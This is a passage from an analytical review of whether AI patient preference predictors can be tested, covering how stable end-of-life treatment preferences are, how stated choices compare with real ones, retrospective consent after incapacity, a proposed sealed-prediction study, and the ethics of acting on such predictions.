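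An earlier review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014), reported more stable preferences. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because some of the older studies counted choices rather than people. Someone who answers 16 questions twice and changes one answer has kept 94% of her choices, but Murali and colleagues would count her as a patient who changed.

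Persistence is a share of choices, so the older way of counting is closer to what a test of an AI proxy needs. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients with Advanced Cancer* gives both kinds of figure for a single choice, between care to prolong life and care for comfort. Of 104 patients, 81% gave the same answer a month later. Over a follow-up of up to three months, 68% never changed their answer. A patient who switched and then switched back counts as unstable in the second figure, even though a proxy following her first answer would have been right at the end. All the patients already had advanced cancer at the first interview, so neither figure measures whether a healthy person's choices hold when that person falls ill.

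### Before and after a stay in hospital

One group of researchers questioned people before and after an illness. They interviewed 401 people over 65 once a year for three years, asking each time how much they would want four life-sustaining treatments in four serious illnesses. They also interviewed the 88 people who spent more than 48 hours in hospital during the study, about two weeks after they went home. This group's average desire for treatment fell after the hospital stay, more for CPR and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments. By the next annual interview, several months later, it was nearly back to its earlier level.

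The annual interviews alone would have shown almost no change. A proxy trained on one year's answers might predict the next year's very well but do badly in the weeks around a serious illness, which is when doctors would consult it. We can't tell how badly from the averages, because the same dip could come from a few people who turned firmly against treatment or from many who became slightly less keen. The extra interview also left out anyone who was too ill to take part.

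Studies of this kind are rare. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) found 39 studies of whether and why older people's wishes change. Only eight measured wishes before and after a particular event. The event was treatment for depression in four studies, entering a hospice in two, a financial constraint in one, and a hospital admission in only one. Robinson and colleagues accepted each study's own definition of change and did not calculate an overall rate. They also note that only two of the studies set out to recruit people over 80.

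Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, followed 82 frail patients in south London, a group much more like the people who might need a proxy. Their median age was 84, and all had recently been ill enough to need urgent care. Three times over six months, the patients rated the importance of six aims from 0 to 4. A rating counted as stable if it never moved by more than one point. The importance of being comfortable was stable for 54 of 63 patients, and the importance of extending life was stable for 33 of 54. Among the other 21, extending life became more important to 14 at some stage and less important to 13, so six patients had changes in both directions.

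The patients also named the aim that mattered most to them, and 82% changed this answer at least once. These changes may have been small, because most patients rated five of the six aims as important, so a slight shift could put a different one first.

The ratings for longer life are more worrying for anyone building a proxy. In each round, 82% to 89% of patients rated comfort as important, so a proxy could usually get that right by assuming everyone wants it. Only 32% to 43% rated longer life as important. Patients disagreed most about this aim and were least consistent in rating it, and a decision about CPR depends heavily on it.

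### Why a choice may not last

Murali and colleagues attribute some of the change to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's present preferences will continue. A healthy person imagining an illness may project her current wishes onto her future self, just as relatives project theirs onto a patient. When asked about life in a wheelchair, she thinks of the walks she would miss and not of what she might enjoy instead. People who are already ill can also mispredict their wishes. Some of Etkind's patients expected their wishes to stay the same and then gave different ratings, while others expected to change and didn't.

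Healthy people may well misjudge dependency in this way. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a review of research on patients with several long-term illnesses, reports that most would accept treatments such as CPR or a ventilator in their existing state of health, but fewer would in an imagined terminal illness or state of dependency. This difference doesn't prove misjudgment, because the imagined states were worse and the patients may have been right about what they would want in them.

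Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. The Hospitalist describes a study in which patients became more willing, with each month in the study, to accept treatment that would leave them with a mild or severe disability. We would expect this if people adapt to illness in ways they had not foreseen. Patients with living wills were more likely to prefer death to disability, but they could change their minds too.

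New information about a prognosis, by contrast, can change a choice without changing the values behind it. Suppose a man wants CPR because he believes that most people who have it go home afterwards. When his doctor tells him how unlikely that is in his condition, he refuses CPR, though he cares about going home as much as before. Murali and colleagues cite four studies of how well patients understood their prognosis. In three of them, patients' understanding was related to whether they changed their wishes. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. A proxy could handle changes like these if researchers asked people what chance of recovery would make a treatment worthwhile, and then gave the proxy the real odds.

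Pain, fear and low mood are harder to allow for because they come and go. In the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards preferring a better life over a longer one, and distressed patients were more likely to change where they wanted to die, some to their home and others to an institution. The review also cites a study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions. A patient who can speak may be able to wait and reconsider a decision. If she is unconscious and the proxy has to work out what she would choose now, the answer may depend on which moment we imagine.

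Adaptation made patients more willing to accept treatment, while the stay in hospital made people less willing. In the cancer study, the patients who changed their choices did not shift consistently toward or away from treatment. Developers therefore can't correct a proxy by making it slightly more or less inclined to choose treatment for everyone who falls ill.

### Wishes that last

The best-known evidence of stability comes from a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed more than 5,700 people with advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, the researchers asked them whether they had been through a major event, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether the event had changed their views or preferences about the end of life. In every round, 97% to 98% of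 those who had been through such an event said their preferences were the same or stronger.

The participants had firm convictions. They had obtained their directives from one of two associations, one that supports a self-chosen death and a Christian one whose document rules out actively ending life. Only 7% of Dutch people have a directive. The method also relied on people noticing and remembering their own changes of mind, and Robinson and colleagues warn that false memories of earlier preferences are surprisingly common. The Dutch figures contain a hint of this. Among members of the first association who had been through a major event, fewer than 2% said in any round that their preferences had changed, but 6% to 10% had amended their directive or written a new one. Some may have been clarifying what they had already said, or replacing an old form with the association's new version.

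van Wijmen and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated stability, and they have no data on their participants' last days. They cite another study in which 37% of patients changed their code status, the instruction on whether to attempt CPR, near the end of life.

Repeating the same scenarios avoids the problem of memory. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports on 85 people in Granada, aged 65 or over, who decided whether they would want treatment in six illnesses and decided again 18 months later. Of these, 86% did not change their preferences. A stay in hospital made no difference to whether preferences changed, but illness and the death of a relative did.

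Auriemma and colleagues found that decisions to refuse treatment were generally more stable than decisions to have it, and that seriously ill people's choices were more stable than those of older people without a serious illness. The second finding is a difficulty for the scenario test, which takes its answers from people who are well. However, in nine studies that looked at changes in health, the same researchers found no consistent link between getting better or worse and changing one's mind.

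In *Longitudinal Health-Related Values Discussions for Patients Undergoing Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant*, patients' specific wishes about end-of-life care were largely the same a year after the gruelling treatment as before it. The main exceptions were people who at first had not wanted to discuss the subject. One declined twice, then said on day 30 that he or she would want CPR and a ventilator. A proxy built before the transplant would have had no answer from this patient to use.

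A person's reasons may last longer than her choices. In *Same, same, but different?*, Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021) asked 52 Swedish adults to rank their ten most important wishes for the end of life, using a deck of 37 cards plus blank ones for wishes of their own. The participants did this twice, between five and a half and 12 months apart. For the median participant, 60% of the wishes were in the top ten both times, whatever their position, compared with about 27% for someone picking from the 37 cards at random. One participant's first choice changed from having a teddy bear to being entitled to euthanasia. Being free of pain, not being short of breath and having loved ones nearby were the wishes most likely to be chosen both times.

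Eneslätt and colleagues closely examined what 12 of the participants had said about their cards and found that people's reasons changed less than their rankings. People sometimes picked a different card for the same reason. This also supports recording why people choose as they do, although none of these participants had to apply their reasons to a treatment decision.

### Do people do what they said they would?

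The evidence so far compares one answer with another. Discrete choice experiments, like the one behind the synthetic cancer patients in the GPT-4 test, allow a comparison with what people actually do. Researchers fit a statistical model to people's hypothetical choices and use it to predict whether each person will take up a real test or treatment. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025) note in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* that such experiments increasingly inform the design of health services, so the accuracy of these predictions matters.

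Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, combined six studies with 844 real decisions about vaccination, treatment for sleep apnoea and tuberculosis, chlamydia screening, a lifestyle programme and pharmacy health checks. The model correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up the offer (sensitivity), but only 34% of those who declined it (specificity, with a confidence interval from 23% to 46%).

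The models were right about 636 of the 844 decisions (75%). Predicting that everyone would accept would have been right 638 times, two more than the models. The models identified 565 of the 638 people who accepted (89%) and 71 of the 206 who declined (34%). These raw counts agree with the pooled estimates.

A study of Dutch parents shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) compared parents' choices in an experiment with their actual decision on vaccinating a newborn against hepatitis B. According to counts Quaife and colleagues took from the study, 39 of 247 parents declined the vaccine, and the model based on the experiment had predicted only six of those refusals.

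Still, the models had some ability to recognise refusals. When they predicted that a person would decline, they were right 49% of the time, about twice the overall refusal rate of 24%.

This evidence applies only partly to life support. The people in these studies were conscious and had to act for themselves, for example by attending an appointment. In the pharmacy study, the model predicted that 88 people would have a health check, and 30 did. Some of the rest may have wanted one but not got round to it. That gap between intention and action wouldn't arise for an unconscious patient, because the doctors act for her. However, a person deciding about a health check is in much the same state as when she answered the survey, unlike somebody in intensive care. Most of the studies also lost track of many participants. The vaccination study had real decisions for only 27% of the experiment's participants.

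The number of options also matters. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* examines whether an experiment should offer as many alternatives as people have in real life. In Quaife's analysis, studies that offered more alternatives predicted refusals better. Scenarios that allow only a yes or a no may therefore miss more refusals.

### What 80% agreement is worth later

Suppose a proxy matches 80% of a person's prior choices, and 70% of those choices would persist. The 70% is an assumption, since none of the studies above measured persistence from good health into incapacity. Call the agreement rate *a* and persistence *s*. If every decision is a yes or a no, the proxy can match what the person would want later in two ways. It may have matched her prior choice, and she has kept to it. Or it may have missed her prior choice, and she has since changed to the answer it gave. If misses and changes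 of mind are unrelated:

later agreement = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)

With these figures, that is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62, or 62%.

If misses and changes of mind are related, the result can be higher or lower. With 20 misses and 30 changes of mind in 100 decisions, the result depends on how many decisions involve both.

| Overlap in 100 decisions | Matched, and she kept her choice | Missed, and she changed her mind | Right later |
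|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| All 20 misses are on choices that change | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| None of the misses is on a choice that changes | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In general:

|*a* + *s* − 1| ≤ later agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *s*|

So an agreement rate of 80% is compatible with anything from 50%, no better than tossing a coin, to 90%.

Firm views are probably both easier to predict and more likely to last, so there is good reason to expect some relationship between whether the proxy matches a choice and whether that choice persists. Suppose 60 of the 100 choices are firm, and the proxy matches 90% of them and 90% persist. Of the other 40, it matches 65% and only 40% persist. Overall, the proxy still matches 80% of the original choices and 70% of them still persist, but it agrees with 68% of the person's later choices.

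Simple mistakes have a similar effect. For the woman who slips one time in ten, a proxy that always gives her settled view has an agreement rate of 90%, and she repeats 82% of her answers when asked again. The formula gives 76% as the share of her later answers the proxy would match, but it would match 90%, because the earlier answers it missed were her slips.

The relationship can also go the other way. Suppose 80 of 100 healthy people say they would refuse a treatment that would leave them disabled, and a proxy predicts refusal for everyone, so its agreement rate is 80%. Then all 100 fall ill, and 30 of those who had refused find that they can live with the disability and now want the treatment. The other 70 people keep their original choices, so persistence is 70%, but the proxy's agreement rate falls to 50% because 50 people now want the treatment. The proxy did well at first because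 it had learned a fear that healthy people share, and some of them lost that fear when they became ill.

A proxy trained on the choices of people who already live with the disability might do the reverse, matching what a woman wants once she is disabled but not what she said when she was healthy. It would score poorly on the scenario test. Whether it should depends on which of her wishes has authority. For someone who agrees with Dworkin that the earlier decision governs, the relevant figure is still 80%.

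If later wishes count, low persistence also narrows the gap between a good proxy and a mediocre one. When a proxy's errors are unrelated to the patient's changes of mind, each extra point of agreement with prior choices adds only 2*s* − 1 points of agreement with later ones, or 0.4 of a point if persistence (*s*) is 70%. A son who matches 68% of his mother's prior choices would match 57% of her later ones, and the AI system's lead over him would shrink from 12 points to about five. He may also have heard her change her mind in the ambulance, and the system, trained on her tablet answers, would not have that information.

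## Can a proxy be checked against someone who is actually incapacitated?

Researchers can't directly measure how many of a person's prior choices persist into incapacity. To score the AI system's decision about CPR for the woman in intensive care, we would want her current answer. But if she could give one, the doctors would ask her instead of the proxy. So the answer is missing whenever the proxy is needed, and a larger study would not supply it.

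If a stroke leaves a person incapacitated, researchers can still collect the answers she gave before it, her answers afterwards if she recovers, and evidence from her behaviour, relatives and medical records.

### How a real case differs from a scenario

In the typical stroke scenario, the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. A real doctor may be much less sure. *Neuropalliative care*, a review of intensive care for brain injuries, notes that even the best forecasts leave wide uncertainty, so doctors and families tend to postpone decisions.

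The decisions also come one after another. Göcking, Gloeckler and colleagues (2023), in *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making*, propose timelines that mark the points during intensive care when the patient's values matter. The woman might need a ventilator on the first day, a breathing hole in her windpipe in the second week and a permanent feeding tube after that. Wanting the ventilator does not mean she would want the other treatments. *Patient preference predictors revisited* attributes the failure of preference predictors to reach hospitals to this kind of mismatch. It argues that their designers treat them as elaborate copies of advance directives, which give a few general preferences regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved. That is a fair criticism of the designs, but the lack of a well-tested tool seems reason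 enough for hospitals not to have adopted one.

In a scenario, the researcher chooses the facts and gives everybody the same ones, but in a hospital a doctor decides which facts to pass on. Medicom's *How to achieve goal concordant care in severe acute brain injury*, a report from a 2024 neurology congress, describes a study in which prognostic scores influenced 46% of family members' decisions. Suppose the woman would want CPR if she had at least a one in five chance of recognising her children again. Her doctors tell the proxy the chance is one in ten, but it is actually three in ten. A proxy that knew her threshold would recommend against CPR. I wouldn't count this as a failure to represent her, because she would have made the same choice on the same information. But researchers can tell such a case from a misjudgment of her values only if somebody recorded what the doctors told the proxy.

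An incapacitated woman's son may have an hour to decide for her, and he may be quarrelling with her sister. *Neuropalliative care* lists stress and strained family relationships among the things that impair relatives' decisions. An AI proxy may depend on what these relatives tell it. If the son says his mother had come to dread nursing homes and her sister says she had come to accept them, the proxy's recommendation could depend on whose account it received. The scenario test does not include relatives' stress or their conflicting accounts.

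Some of these differences favour the scenario. In *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome*, Olivecrona and Honeybul (2017) asked 609 healthcare workers how much disability they would accept after an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve swelling from a large stroke. The participants first heard a talk about the results of clinical trials and could ask questions. About 30% would accept being unable to walk or look after themselves without help. Olivecrona and Honeybul argue that the participants met the conditions for informed consent, whereas people deciding in a real emergency may be too hurried and distressed to think about the long term. The participants had a better explanation than most families get, but they were still imagining the stroke.

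### Asking patients who recover

Some patients recover and can say whether they approve of what the doctors did. This retrospective consent is as close as researchers can get to asking the incapacitated person.

Schwiddessen, Malinova and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, followed up patients at a German hospital who had had bleeding in the brain. Surgeons had delivered a clot-dissolving drug through minimally invasive surgery. In telephone interviews an average of six years later, 52 of 58 respondents (90%) approved of the treatment, including all 27 patients who answered for themselves and 25 of the 31 relatives who answered for a patient. All 33 respondents approved where the patient could at least walk unaided, compared with 19 of 25 where the patient was more disabled or had died.

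A larger German study found much less approval. Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, asked 704 patients of a neurological intensive care unit, or their relatives, whether they would agree to the treatment again, given the outcome a year later. Only 51% would. Approval was 94% for patients with little or no disability, 76% for those with mild to moderate disability and 19% for those with severe disability. Relatives of patients who had died approved in 38% of cases, so some families apparently thought death was better than severe disability. About 90% of respondents were satisfied with the hospital stay, whatever the outcome, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed that many of them would refuse the treatment if asked again.

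The two studies' results differ most for people left severely disabled by a brain haemorrhage. In Kiphuth's study, 3 of 41 approved, compared with 8 of 11 in Schwiddessen's. The treatments were different, and Schwiddessen's respondents had had years to adapt. They were also a more select group. Schwiddessen and colleagues had answers about only 63 of the 204 patients they could have followed up, while Kiphuth and colleagues lost track of only 29 of the 796 people admitted.

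### How 90% approval can mean 27%

Suppose doctors treat 100 incapacitated patients. Thirty recover enough to answer, and 27 of them approve. That is 90% of those asked, but nobody knows what the other 70 would have said. If all 70 would have disapproved, only 27% of the whole group approve. If all 70 would have approved, the figure is 97%. In general:

lowest possible approval = number who approved / number treated

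highest possible approval = (number treated − number who did not approve) / number treated

The same calculation works for real studies. The last row of the table comes from a study at a London psychiatric hospital in which researchers asked recovered patients whether doctors had made the right decisions for them.

| Group | Treated | Approved | Did not approve | Approval among those who answered | Possible approval in the whole group |
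|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100 | 27 | 3 | 90% | 27% to 97% |
| Schwiddessen and colleagues, patients' own answers | 312 | 27 | 0 | 100% | 9% to 100% |
| Schwiddessen and colleagues, relatives' answers included | 312 | 52 | 6 | 90% | 17% to 98% |
| London psychiatric patients who had lacked capacity | 115 | 29 | 6 | 83% | 25% to 95% |

Even if we leave out the dead, who have no opinion now, only 27 of the 80 haemorrhage patients known to be alive when the interviews began answered for themselves.

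The true approval rates are probably well below the headline figures, though they are unlikely to be at either end of these ranges. Most of the missing patients died or were left too disabled to answer, and approval was much lower for such patients in Kiphuth's study, where 31% of the answers for the severely disabled and the dead combined were favourable. If the 70 missing patients in the invented example approved at that rate, overall approval would be 49%. Olivecrona and Honeybul describe a trial of skull surgery for stroke patients over 60 in which 25 of the 27 survivors were severely disabled, and 16 of those 25 could not communicate well enough to answer the question.

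Including relatives' answers narrows the range only on the assumption that relatives know what the patient would say. A test of an AI proxy can't rely on that assumption, because it is meant to show whether the proxy predicts the patient's answers better than relatives do.

### Why approval doesn't show what the patient wanted

Even if every patient who recovers gives an answer, the results could mislead. Suppose each of the 100 patients had said beforehand that she would want the treatment only if she had at least a 50% chance of recovering. The doctors know the chance is 30% but treat everyone anyway. Thirty patients recover, and all of them say they are glad they were treated. Approval among those who can answer is 100%, even though the doctors went against the wishes of all 100 patients.

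A recovered patient knows how her treatment turned out, which nobody knew when the decision was made, and her values may have changed since. Kwan, Schneider and Ullman (2019), in *Decompressive Craniectomy*, mention that about four in five of 28 patients who had part of the skull removed approved of the operation afterwards, and suggest that these patients may have adapted to their disabilities. Olivecrona and Honeybul make a similar point, but concede that it would be hard to call the operation contrary to a patient's interests if she survives and doesn't regret it. Her approval may well be good evidence that the treatment benefited her, but it is weaker evidence that a proxy correctly predicted whether she would have consented.

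Retrospective consent also leaves out patients who die after doctors withhold or withdraw treatment. Such deaths are common. In a study of severe brain injury in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, 63 of the 68 patients who died in hospital did so after a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. So the interviews cover patients who received treatment and then did well. In the invented example, a proxy that recommended treatment for everybody would be right about 27 of the 30 people who could answer, a score of 90%, without using any information about them.

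Approval means even less when the patient hardly remembers the decision. Some emergency trials use deferred consent, in which researchers enrol a patient who can't consent and later ask the patient or a representative for permission. In *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent*, van der Wal, Grim and colleagues (2024) surveyed Dutch patients about six months after a trial that compared two oxygen levels for people on ventilators. Of the 362 they contacted, 197 replied. Sixty-one percent were content that the trial had started without their consent, 25% were neutral, and only one was unhappy.

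But the trial had excluded 125 other patients because they or their representatives refused consent, so the survey missed the people most likely to object. Fifty-nine percent of respondents hadn't known they were in the trial. Of the 61 who had signed the consent form themselves, only 21 remembered doing so. The stakes were also low, since patients in the two groups fared about equally well. Even so, people with a better quality of life were more likely to be content. Someone who can't remember signing a form is unlikely to remember exactly what she would have wanted when she fell ill, so researchers need a record from before the illness.

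### Behaviour, relatives and records

A patient who can't make a decision may still show what she likes and dislikes. If she relaxes when her son sits with her, or keeps pulling at a tube, that behavior should be given some weight when checking the proxy. Whether it counts against a prediction based on her earlier wishes depends on whether the proxy has to match her present ones.

Families also find such signs hard to read. *Perception of diagnosis by family caregivers in severe brain injury patients*, a study from China, asked 101 family caregivers how conscious their relative was and compared their answers with a standard clinical assessment. Only 57 were right (kappa = 0.217), though caregivers who provided hands-on care did considerably better. If families often can't tell whether a patient is aware, researchers should be wary of a family's report that the patient looked as if she wanted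 to live.

Behaviour is a better check on everyday decisions. Suppose a proxy predicts that Ruth, the woman with advanced dementia, will be calmer if she bathes in the evening. Carers can try morning and evening baths in random order, and an observer who doesn't know the prediction can rate her distress. They can repeat this for weeks, which they can't do with a decision about CPR. The results would show whether the proxy can predict what keeps her comfortable now, but not whether it can predict what she would say about antibiotics.

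When a patient has died, relatives can report on what happened. But they may have made the decision themselves, and few people want to conclude that they chose wrongly. Caring for a survivor can also affect relatives' answers, as Kiphuth and colleagues acknowledge. Relatives supplied 102 of the 161 answers about severely disabled patients in that study, so its 19% approval rate mostly reflects what families thought. In Schwiddessen's study, patients who answered for themselves rated their quality of life at 64 out of 100 on average, while relatives answering for other patients rated it at 39. Those other patients were sicker, so some of the gap is real, but the study can't show how much.

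Researchers also use relatives' reports to measure goal-concordant care, meaning treatment that fits the patient's goals. In *Goal-Concordant Care After Severe Acute Brain Injury*, the families of 214 patients said whether the patient would put longer life or comfort first, and which of the two the current treatment was meant to achieve. They thought 118 patients would put longer life first and 71 would put comfort first, and they were unsure about 25. They described the treatment as aimed at comfort for only 23 patients, so by the families' accounts, at least 48 of the 71 were not receiving comfort-focused care.

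Some of that is probably a serious failure, but a patient who would put comfort first in the long run might still accept a few days of aggressive treatment while doctors found out how badly she was hurt. The standard is also the family's opinion, so a proxy that agreed with every family would get a perfect score for goal-concordant care, even for patients whose families were wrong.

An advance directive at least comes from the patient, but only 17 of 184 patients in the Pacific Northwest study had one on record. Three of these directives only named a decision-maker, and the hospital couldn't find the contents of another two. Nine patients refused life-sustaining treatment if their condition was terminal, incurable or irreversible, and doctors often don't yet know whether it is. The other three refused it outright. A clear directive can be used to check a proxy that has never seen it, but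 it records a choice the patient made while well and can't show whether that choice persisted.

Hospital records are plentiful, but the orders in them may not match what patients wanted. In a post on a BMJ blog, the developers of a planned AI tool for resuscitation decisions say they had to decide whether it should predict the code status a patient had, the one she would have wanted, the one she and her doctor would have agreed on, or whether anybody would attempt CPR. These can all differ. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. At that rate, a proxy that matched every patient's wishes would appear wrong about 70% of the time if it were checked against the orders.

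### Patients who recover from psychiatric crises

Psychiatric crises come closer to a fair test because many people recover from them, and some have several. Someone with bipolar disorder who has had three manic episodes knows a good deal about what a fourth would be like. Between episodes, she can write a plan covering which drugs she would accept, when she would want to be in hospital and who should look after her children. She may reject all of it in the next crisis, but once she has recovered, she can say whether the plan or the rejection expressed what she wanted.

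The London study in the table shows how such follow-up might work. Its researchers interviewed 200 people soon after admission and judged that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. They saw 94 of the 115 again about a month later. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 said that doctors had made the right decisions on their behalf. Of the 59 who had not regained it, 49 could answer the question, and only 20 of those said the decisions had been right.

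The researchers assessed each person's capacity before asking for their opinion, so that agreement with the doctors could not influence the assessment. A test of an AI proxy should follow the same order. Otherwise an assessor may decide that a patient who thanks her doctors has recovered and that one who complains is still ill.

These patients were judging their doctors' decisions, not plans they had written themselves. Some were still in hospital and might have thought that agreeing would get them home sooner, although the interviewer stressed that he was independent of the doctors treating them. People who respond well to a treatment may also be more likely both to regain capacity and to approve of the treatment. If a patient had written a plan beforehand, researchers could compare what she asked for, what she said during the crisis, and what she thought afterwards. They could then test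 how well a proxy trained on her other records predicts the first and the last.

### Sealed predictions

Earp and colleagues recommend supplementing the scenario test, where possible, with a study of people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from data collected before the loss, then compare them with the preferences people express shortly before losing capacity and after regaining it. A full version of the study might have six steps.

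1. Researchers recruit people who face a foreseeable risk of temporary incapacity, such as patients waiting for major heart surgery or people with recurrent mania.
2. Shortly beforehand, each person says what they would want in the decisions most likely to arise. The developers never see these answers.
3. The AI proxy, a relative chosen by the person and a rule that always gives the most common answer all predict the choices. An outsider keeps the predictions sealed, and the doctors treating the person don't see them.
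4. If an unforeseen decision comes up during the incapacity, researchers save a copy of the facts the doctors have at that moment. All three predictors work from that copy before anyone knows the outcome.
5. After recovery, an assessor who hasn't seen the predictions checks that the person has regained capacity. The person then says what they would have wanted given the saved facts and, as a separate question, whether they are glad about what the doctors did.
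6. Researchers score all three predictors on the same decisions, once against the earlier answers and once against the later ones, and report how many people could not answer.

Sealing the predictions matters for two reasons. People who read an AI system's reasoning may be persuaded by it, as some of ACPAgent's participants seem to have been. And if doctors acted on the predictions, the proxy would affect which patients lived to be interviewed.

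The scores on the earlier and later answers measure different things. If the AI system beat the relatives only on the earlier answers, it would have learned what people say when they are well, but would have no advantage in predicting what they think after being ill. If it did worse on both than simply predicting the most common answer, its personal data would not have helped.

People's answers would change a little anyway, so the study also needs a comparison group who have similar surgery, remain able to make their own decisions, and answer the same questions at the same times. If 15% of the comparison group's answers change and 30% of the incapacitated group's do, the illness and its aftermath probably account for much of the difference.

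Hindsight is harder to remove, because a patient can't forget that she survived. A partial remedy is to show her the saved facts from another patient's very similar case without telling her how it ended. If she approves of the treatment she had but would refuse it in the other case, knowing that she survived has probably influenced her judgment of her own.

The main obstacle is the number of people a study would have to recruit. Suppose one in 20 surgical patients is incapacitated long enough to face a decision that depends on their values, and researchers can interview 60% of those patients afterwards. They would have to recruit about 1,670 people to get 50 complete cases. A study of recurrent psychiatric crises would need fewer recruits, but success at predicting which drug someone would accept during mania is weak evidence that a proxy can predict their wishes about CPR.

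As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an AI proxy on people who then became incapacitated. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* and Thiha and colleagues' study all relied on people who could answer for themselves.

A study of planned surgery also wouldn't cover people like the woman in intensive care, whose stroke was unexpected. To study them, researchers would have to collect answers and sealed predictions from a large group of older adults, then wait for some of them to have strokes. If 1% of the group had a stroke each year that left them unable to decide, a group of 5,000 would produce 50 cases a year. Many of those patients would die or never regain the ability to answer, and researchers would have to account for their missing answers in the range of possible results.

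## Does a matching decision count as a good one?

Even if the AI system in the opening case predicted the woman's answers better than her son does, it would still be an open question whether doctors should act on its predictions.

1. Respecting the autonomy of someone who can't decide means deciding as she would have decided.
2. The more accurate predictor does this more often.
3. Nothing else about how the decision comes about matters enough to outweigh this.
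4. Doctors should therefore follow the more accurate predictor.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision is the right one to make. An agreement rate can help answer the question, but it can't establish the moral claim.

### Does respect mean getting the right answer?

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, rejects the first premise, arguing that respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the right treatment. One of his arguments is that if matching a patient's preferences were enough, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient whenever there was good reason to think she would want one. She might well have wanted it, but the doctor would still have taken the decision away from her.

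Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the two cases differ. Deceiving a competent patient overrides her choice, whereas an unconscious patient has no current choice to override, so doctors have to look to the values she held when she could last decide. They also point out that if respect always required explicit and specific consent, doctors would violate autonomy whenever they gave emergency treatment to an unconscious person.

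*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) reports that Annoni was not persuaded, and answered that the patient must have expressed the preference through an act of self-determination. Funer and Hempeler make a similar distinction, drawing on the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock. A woman who writes an advance directive makes a decision, and the document is more than evidence of what she would decide. Similarly, if a lawyer correctly guesses that a man would leave his house to his niece, the man still hasn't made a will leaving it to her.

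Both sides seem partly right. A prediction doesn't have the force of a decision, so a clear directive should override even a very accurate proxy. But when there is no directive, the alternative is another person's guess, so the prediction's accuracy counts in its favour. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, argues that if autonomy means weighing the options and deciding for oneself, neither an AI prediction nor a relative's decision supports it.

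Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, don't accept the first premise as it stands. When the critic Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict what the patient would choose or what best fits her values, they chose her values. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from agreeing to intravenous drugs. They would not withhold the drugs for that reason alone. But if she had refused the drugs in a scenario, the usual test would count the P4's recommendation to give them as a mistake.

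A P4 that worked as intended could therefore be better than its agreement rate suggests. But developers could also excuse almost any mistake by saying that the P4 had understood the patient's deeper values. To prevent this, they could ask her beforehand whether she would want doctors to ignore her fear of needles if she were unconscious.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose a predictor correctly predicts that the woman would refuse CPR, based on the fact that most people with her education and postcode would. Some critics think following this prediction would still fail to respect her. The strictest version of their view, which *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* attributes to the philosopher Stephen John, is that a decision for her should rest only on reasons, values and evidence she would have considered herself.

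In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares population-based predictors to statistical sentencing. A judge should not give a man a longer sentence because people of his race reoffend more often. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the judge imposes a sentence the man doesn't want, whereas the doctors are trying to follow a patient's wishes.

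Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect a grandfather's wish about treatment in a coma without knowing why he holds it. They add that relatives can check any reasons a P4 cites from the patient's own writing. But Basu's tests suggest that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its prediction.

A predictor that is right for the wrong reason may be wrong in the next scenario, but researchers can detect that by changing the scenario. It is harder to answer the objection that a statistical prediction would disrespect the person even if it were right in every scenario.

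Whether a matching decision counts as a good one may depend on the patient. The philosopher Mainz points out that people can have preferences about how others work out their wishes, as well as about treatment. One woman might hate the idea of doctors consulting statistics about people like her, while another might not mind as long as they got the answer right. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict these preferences too. But using a P4 to predict whether patients would accept a P4 at all is circular, so someone needs to ask them while they can still answer.

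### Is a P4 feasible, and could it change what people want?

Sharadin also attacks the second premise. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which doesn't obviously equip it to predict medical choices, any more than predicting the climate equips a climate model to do so. A language model's answers can also vary with the politeness or punctuation of the question, and different versions of a P4 may make different predictions about the same patient.

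Earp and colleagues accept that wording matters, but note that it affects people's answers too. They suggest techniques such as combining the answers to several versions of a question. In a small test by Thiha and colleagues, a P4 predicted people's choices better than their relatives did. This is weak evidence of how accurate such systems are in general, but it makes it hard to argue that a P4 isn't technically feasible.

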